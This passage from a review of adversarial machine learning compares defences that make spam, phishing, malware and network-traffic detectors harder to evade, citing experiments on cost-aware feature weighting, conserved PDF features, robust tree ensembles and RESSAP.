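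drop in score ≤ Σ (|w_i|/a_i) × a_i|x′_i − x_i| ≤ (largest |w_i|/a_i) × cost

An attacker with a budget of B can therefore lower the score by at most B times the largest ratio of weight to cost. Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for the feature with this ratio, so the owner should keep the ratio small. For a given total weight, making each weight proportional to its feature's cost minimizes the largest ratio. If all changes cost the same, the weights should be equal.

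The three filters below each have a bias of −3 and a total weight of 6. The costs add up to 9, so the proportional filter gives "pills" five ninths of the weight.

| Filter | Weight of "pills" | Weight of each other word | Largest weight per unit of cost | Lowest cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Even | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Proportional to cost | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

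The original filter matches the proportional one only because the spammer can't delete part of a word. If they could, losing 3 points would cost 3.75 with the original weights, 2.5 with even weights and 4.5 with proportional weights. The proportional filter also avoids the even filter's mistakes on ordinary mail. It lets through the newsletter with "free", "offer" and "click", and it blocks an email whose only listed word is "pills".

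The example is favourable because "pills" is both hard to remove and good evidence of spam. A feature can be hard to remove and still be useless for telling spam from legitimate mail. Every email needs a recipient's address, for instance, so weight on that feature would raise the scores of both.

How hard a feature is to fake also depends on its easiest substitute. If "tablets" sells as well as "pills", a spammer can swap one for the other with little effort, and a filter with most of its weight on "pills" becomes very easy to evade. The filter's owner therefore has to deal with cross-substitution before weighting features by how hard they are to fake.

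Sec-SVM, the malware detector with limits on its weights, could apply the rule directly by setting higher weight limits for features that are harder to fake.

### One cheap feature can undo the rest

Ordinary training ignores how hard it is for an attacker to change each feature. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured the consequences for four standard phishing detectors. Their dataset contains 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They scored changes by the time required, from one unit for something a phisher can do within a day, such as installing a free security certificate, to four units for changes that take weeks, such as building up a site's traffic. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four detectors caught, they searched for the set of changes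 with the lowest total score that would let the site evade detection.

The detectors were excellent on unaltered sites, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.979. But the median effort needed to evade each one was 2 units, the same as changing one easily altered feature from suspicious to legitimate. More than 80% of the edits in these attacks involved three features per detector.

Allagan and colleagues then kept only eight features, most of them hard to change. Accuracy fell from 93–97% to 87–90%, but the median evasion cost stayed at 2 because one of the eight was the security certificate, which at least 97% of the easiest attacks changed first. When the researchers also ruled out completely faking features such as a domain's age, attackers could not disguise 17% to 19% of sites from the three tree-based detectors within budget. They could still evade logistic regression every time.

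The researchers conclude that the choice of learning algorithm cannot raise the cost of evasion while low-cost changes remain available. They prove that if one change at the lowest cost disguises a given share of sites, at least that share can evade detection at that cost. This is true almost by definition, and the share depends on the classifier. None of the four detectors took cost into account in training, so a detector that gave the certificate less weight might have done better with the same features. The data set is also old, and the costs are the researchers' estimates.

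### Features an attack cannot do without

Some features are effectively impossible to fake. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it on its own destroys the item's malicious function, and they looked for such features in malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, and two of the detectors they studied, SL2013 and Hidost, record which chains of references a file contains. For example, the chain "/OpenAction/JS" leads to JavaScript that runs when somebody opens the file.

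They found the conserved features by experiment:

1. Delete one object from a malicious file and run the result in a sandbox, an isolated computer that watches for malicious behaviour. If the file still misbehaves, the matching feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each object that passed the first test with one from a harmless file, and run the file again. If it still misbehaves, the feature is not conserved either.
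3. Combine the results from all the files. Drop a feature if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in, along with any features that depend on it.

Very few features survived. Tong and colleagues also translated the results to a binary-feature version of PDFRate, a detector that relies on a file's content and details such as its size and author. They then checked whether an l1 penalty would have found the same features.

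| Detector | Features | Conserved features | Conserved features in an l1 selection of the same size | Features l1 had to keep to include them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | 3 | 510 |
| Hidost | 961 | 7 | 3 | 154 |
| PDFRate, yes/no | 135 | 4 | 1 | 83 |

An l1 penalty keeps the features that best separate malicious from harmless files in the training data. Some of those, such as a missing author's name, reflect only an attacker's laziness, and the attacker can easily fill in the name. Conserved features may separate the two kinds of file poorly, since harmless files can need them too. For example, one of SL2013's eight conserved features is "/Pages", which leads to the document's pages.

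An owner who keeps only the few most predictive features will therefore tend to discard the ones the attacker can't change. This adds to Li and Vorobeychik's case against aggressive feature reduction. One remedy is to test which features are conserved and keep those regardless of how well they predict.

However, a classifier that uses only the conserved features misses too much ordinary malware. A version of SL2013 with just those eight features withstood every attack by EvadeML, a program that disguises PDF files, while a version with eight features chosen by l1 did badly. But at a false positive rate of 4%, the conserved-feature version missed 11% of ordinary malware. Flagging every file with JavaScript was only slightly worse, missing 14% at the same false positive rate.

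### Training on feature lists, testing on real files

Tong and colleagues found a better use for conserved features in retraining with adversarial examples (RAD). RAD's simulated attacker edits feature values, and the result may not match any working file. To test whether this training protects against real attacks, they used EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDFs. EvadeML starts with random variants of a malicious file, runs each in a sandbox to check that it still works, keeps the ones the detector scores as least malicious, and alters those again for up to 20 generations.

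They compared three kinds of retraining. The first used simulated attackers who could change any feature, the second used simulated attackers who could change any feature except the conserved ones, and the third used EvadeML itself. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

| Detector | No retraining | Any feature can change | Conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
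|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

For the two detectors based on file structure, retraining on unrestricted changes helped but left a large gap. Retraining with seven or eight conserved features held constant closed most or all of it. This is probably because an unrestricted simulated attacker often deletes the code that makes a file malicious. The harmless remains are still labeled as malware in training, so the detector learns to ignore its most dependable evidence and becomes more likely to flag ordinary files. Holding the conserved features constant also improved detection on unaltered files at low false positive rates, which fits this explanation.

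Hidost is an updated version of SL2013 that merges chains of references with the same or similar meaning, much as equivalence-based classification merges synonyms. Before retraining, however, Hidost was easier to evade than SL2013. EvadeML can insert and delete objects as well as swap them, and merging doesn't protect against insertion or deletion.

It is unclear how precisely the owner must identify the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, as a human expert might, the share of attacks withstood rose from 87% to 100% for SL2013 but fell from 100% to 53% for Hidost.

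Retraining on EvadeML looks best for SL2013, but in most cases it left detectors unable to catch any malware disguised by MalGAN, a neural network that adds features to evade detection, whereas detectors retrained with conserved features fixed caught all of it.

Even conserved features can fail if the detector measures them badly. The PDF format allows a name such as "JavaScript" to be written in numerical codes, which hides it from PDFRate without changing the file's behaviour. When the researchers disguised files this way, a detector based only on conserved features caught none of them. They had tested the features against deletion and replacement by harmless objects, but this attack substituted an equivalent spelling, which is another form of cross-substitution. The retrained yes/no version of PDFRate still caught 98%, probably because it also relied on other features.

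Later work on malware also found that unrealistic training attacks can be a poor substitute for real ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that training on altered feature lists had no noticeable effect against an attack on real files. Neither restricting the features to possible values nor quadrupling the budget helped. The simulated attacks changed either a few features or nearly all of them, while the real attack produced files that resembled unaltered ones and lay in a region of feature space that training had never covered.

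*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that adversarial training should include every change an attacker can make to a real file, and no others. The PDF results support this, because excluding impossible changes made the simulated attacks more useful, and training on a single real attack left the detectors vulnerable to others.

### Choosing hard-to-change features in advance

An owner who knows which features are hard to change can also build the detector from those alone. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) picked 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to change without the source code. Some count things that are easier to add than remove, such as imported functions, and others record signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature. They compared this set with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, by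 running eight automatic attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught.

A random forest using the 40 features withstood the attacks on 98.5% of samples, compared with 81.0% using EMBER, while its area under the ROC curve fell from 96.2% to 94.6%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a program like the most similar programs in its training data, went from withstanding no attacks to withstanding 93.5%, so the choice of learning algorithm matters less once the easily faked features are removed.

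Gimenez and colleagues got even better results by selecting features automatically. They took 1,033 examples of attacks, dropped every EMBER feature that any of the attacks had lowered, and trained a random forest on the remaining features. The classifier withstood every test attack and had an area under the curve of 95.2%. However, the examples and the test attacks came from the same software package, so a new kind of attack might lower features that these did not.

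Their other method, ERDALT, learns to combine features that attackers exchange. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx. One count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can use the sum. In effect, it learns equivalence classes from observed attacks, without a thesaurus. A neural network with ERDALT withstood 96% of attacks, up from 82%, and its area under the curve rose from 91.6% to 93.0%. Dropping the fragile features did better on both measures, which is a reason to try that simpler method first.

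*A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) rates how easily an attacker can change each feature of network traffic, from 0 to 1. The score is the geometric mean of five parts, so a zero in any part makes the score zero. The destination address scores zero this way because traffic sent elsewhere never reaches its target. The delay between packets scores high because an attacker can wait before sending the next one. Other parts lower the score for features with few possible values or with many related features that would have to change too.

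The owner then drops the high-scoring features or replaces them with a neutral value. elShehaby and Matrawy report that, on three public data sets, detection was solid and evasion succeeded far less often. The scores come from rules about networks, so they require no simulated attacks, but they are only as good as those rules.

### Forests that spread their reliance

Dropping a feature that is easy to fake discards whatever evidence it held. Some methods for decision trees keep such features but make the classifier rely on them less. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of tests, each on one feature, and a random forest combines the votes of many trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data, and each test is chosen from a random subset of features. Trees have no feature weights to even out, but they can still depend on a few features. Yang and Chen (2018), in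 *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, built an ordinary random forest of 100 trees on a spam collection with 57 features, and nine of those features each appeared in at least 80 trees.

Their method multiplies a feature's score, whenever a tree considers it for a question, by

exp(−r × d/c)

where c is the cost of changing the feature and d measures how vulnerable it is. A feature has a high d if its questions separate malicious from harmless items sharply and affect many items, because changing it is then likely to flip the label. The owner sets r, which controls how much robustness counts. With r = 1.5 and a cost of 1, a feature with a d of 0.53 keeps 45% of its score. If changing it costs 5, it keeps 85%.

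The method also conceals which trees it will use. It groups the trees so that different groups share few features, then classifies each new item with a few trees drawn at random from every group.

On the spam collection, attackers who could change four features succeeded 64% of the time against an ordinary forest and 35% against the new one. On network traffic with 14 features, attackers who could change three succeeded 95% of the time against the ordinary forest and 55% against the new one. The new forest detected unaltered attacks almost as well as the ordinary one. Yang and Chen also tested Kołcz and Teo's averaging with logistic regression, and attackers always succeeded more often against it than against their forests. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the defense from the effect of the classifier, because forests and logistic regression are different kinds of classifier.

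These experiments do not test giving more weight to features that are harder to fake. Yang and Chen assumed that every feature was equally hard to change, so c had no effect on which features the trees used. They tested something closer to Kołcz and Teo's original idea of spreading reliance across features, with random choice added.

### Trees trained against a priced attack

In its experiments, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rates the cost of raising each feature and the cost of lowering it separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. Direction matters because an attacker can easily strip a digital signature from malware but can hardly add one from Microsoft. Each rating sets how far the simulated attacker can move the feature in that direction, as a percentage of the feature's maximum value.

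The training algorithm uses these ranges when it evaluates each possible question for a tree. Suppose the question is whether a value is above 5, and the attacker can lower that value by up to 3. A spam item with a value of 7 could then fall on either side. The algorithm puts each uncertain item on whichever side makes the question less useful, then picks the question that is still the most useful. A feature that is easy to change makes many items uncertain, so the trees tend to leave it out or use it at safer thresholds.

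They tested the method on malicious links posted on Twitter, using about 296,000 items for training and 127,000 for testing. Most of the 25 features describe the chain of redirects behind a link. Spammers can easily add redirects, but some changes to the final page would require renting more servers from hosts that tolerate crime. An exact solver then found the disguise with the lowest total penalty for each detector. Each unit of change carried a penalty of 1, 2 or 4 for features with the first three ratings, and features with the fourth rating could not be changed.

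| Ranges assumed in training | Average cost of evasion | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.010 | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| 3% for every feature | 0.080 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% |
| 5% for every feature | 0.133 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| 10% for every feature | 0.156 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% |
| 8%, 4%, 2% and 0%, by cost | 0.099 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% |
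| 12%, 6%, 3% and 0%, by cost | 0.106 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% |

The headline result, a 10.6-fold rise in the cost of evasion, comes from the last row. The classifier in the row above is the better choice for most owners. It raises the cost almost as much, 9.9-fold, and at a false positive rate of 1% it catches 96% of spam, compared with 79% for the one in the last row.

With wide ranges, treating all features alike raised the cost of evasion even further, to 0.133 and 0.156. Cost-based training therefore doesn't give the most robust detector, even by the cost measure it uses, but it loses much less accuracy for a similar level of protection.

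Some of that advantage may come from the algorithm rather than the costs, because the detectors with equal ranges were trained with an older method. On four other data sets, where both methods used equal ranges, evading the new method's boosted trees required changes about 1.25 times as large as evading the older method's. Chen and colleagues did not run their algorithm with equal ranges on the Twitter data, a test that would have separated the two effects.

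Wider ranges are not always safer either. With ranges of 32%, 16%, 8% and 0%, the cost of evasion fell to 0.034 and false positives rose to 9.6%. The owner has to find suitable ranges by trial and error, and the ratings behind them are judgements. Training and testing used the same ratings, so the test can't show what happens if the owner misjudges which features are hard for spammers to fake.

The attacker's budget is just as hard to estimate, since it depends on what a successful evasion is worth. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) points out that attackers may value some items more than others. A fraudster would spend more to disguise a large transaction than a small one, so a single budget for all items may leave the most damaging ones underprotected. *CaFA* (2025) provides attacks for testing classifiers on tabular data, which minimise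 the attacker's effort while keeping each altered record consistent with the rules of its database.

### RESSAP and stability under noise

Costs take expert knowledge to estimate, and a recent method tries to do without them. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, cite Kołcz and Teo's reweighting as a related approach. Their method, RESSAP, starts with a trained classifier and gives each feature two scores:

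- Importance is how much accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled among the items, as a share of the total for all features.
- Stability is 1 minus the feature's share of the total change in accuracy when small random noise is added to each feature in turn.

A feature's resilience is the sum of its importance and stability. RESSAP trains several classifiers on feature sets of increasing size. Half of the sets contain the features with the highest resilience, a quarter those with the highest importance, and a quarter those with the highest stability. RESSAP also adds random noise to the training data and uses a randomly chosen third or so of the classifiers to judge each new item.

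Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues compared RESSAP with an SVM, using an attack by Nelson and colleagues that searches for small changes by sending test items.

| Version | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| RESSAP without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |

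Evading RESSAP also took more test items than evading the SVM in 78% of cases. Choosing the features made the largest difference, and choosing classifiers at random made very little.

The evidence is thin. The experiment used 600 artificial items with 10 features, labelled by whether their distance from zero was above the median, and included no comparison with other robust classifiers. The attack was designed for classifiers that assign one of the two labels to a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. A combination of classifiers may not have such a region, so the search may have missed small changes that would have worked.

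The resilience score can be the same for an important feature as for a useless one. It equals 1 plus the feature's share of importance minus its share of sensitivity to noise. A feature with 30% of the importance and 30% of the sensitivity therefore gets a score of 1, and so does a feature with none of either. Noise in the features that matter to a classifier often affects it, so the two shares can cancel out.

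Stability under noise also measures how the classifier reacts to small accidental changes, which has little to do with how hard it is to change a feature deliberately. In the phishing data, slight random noise in the security certificate feature might barely affect a detector's accuracy, yet a phisher can replace the certificate within a day. A domain's age could look less stable and still take months to fake.
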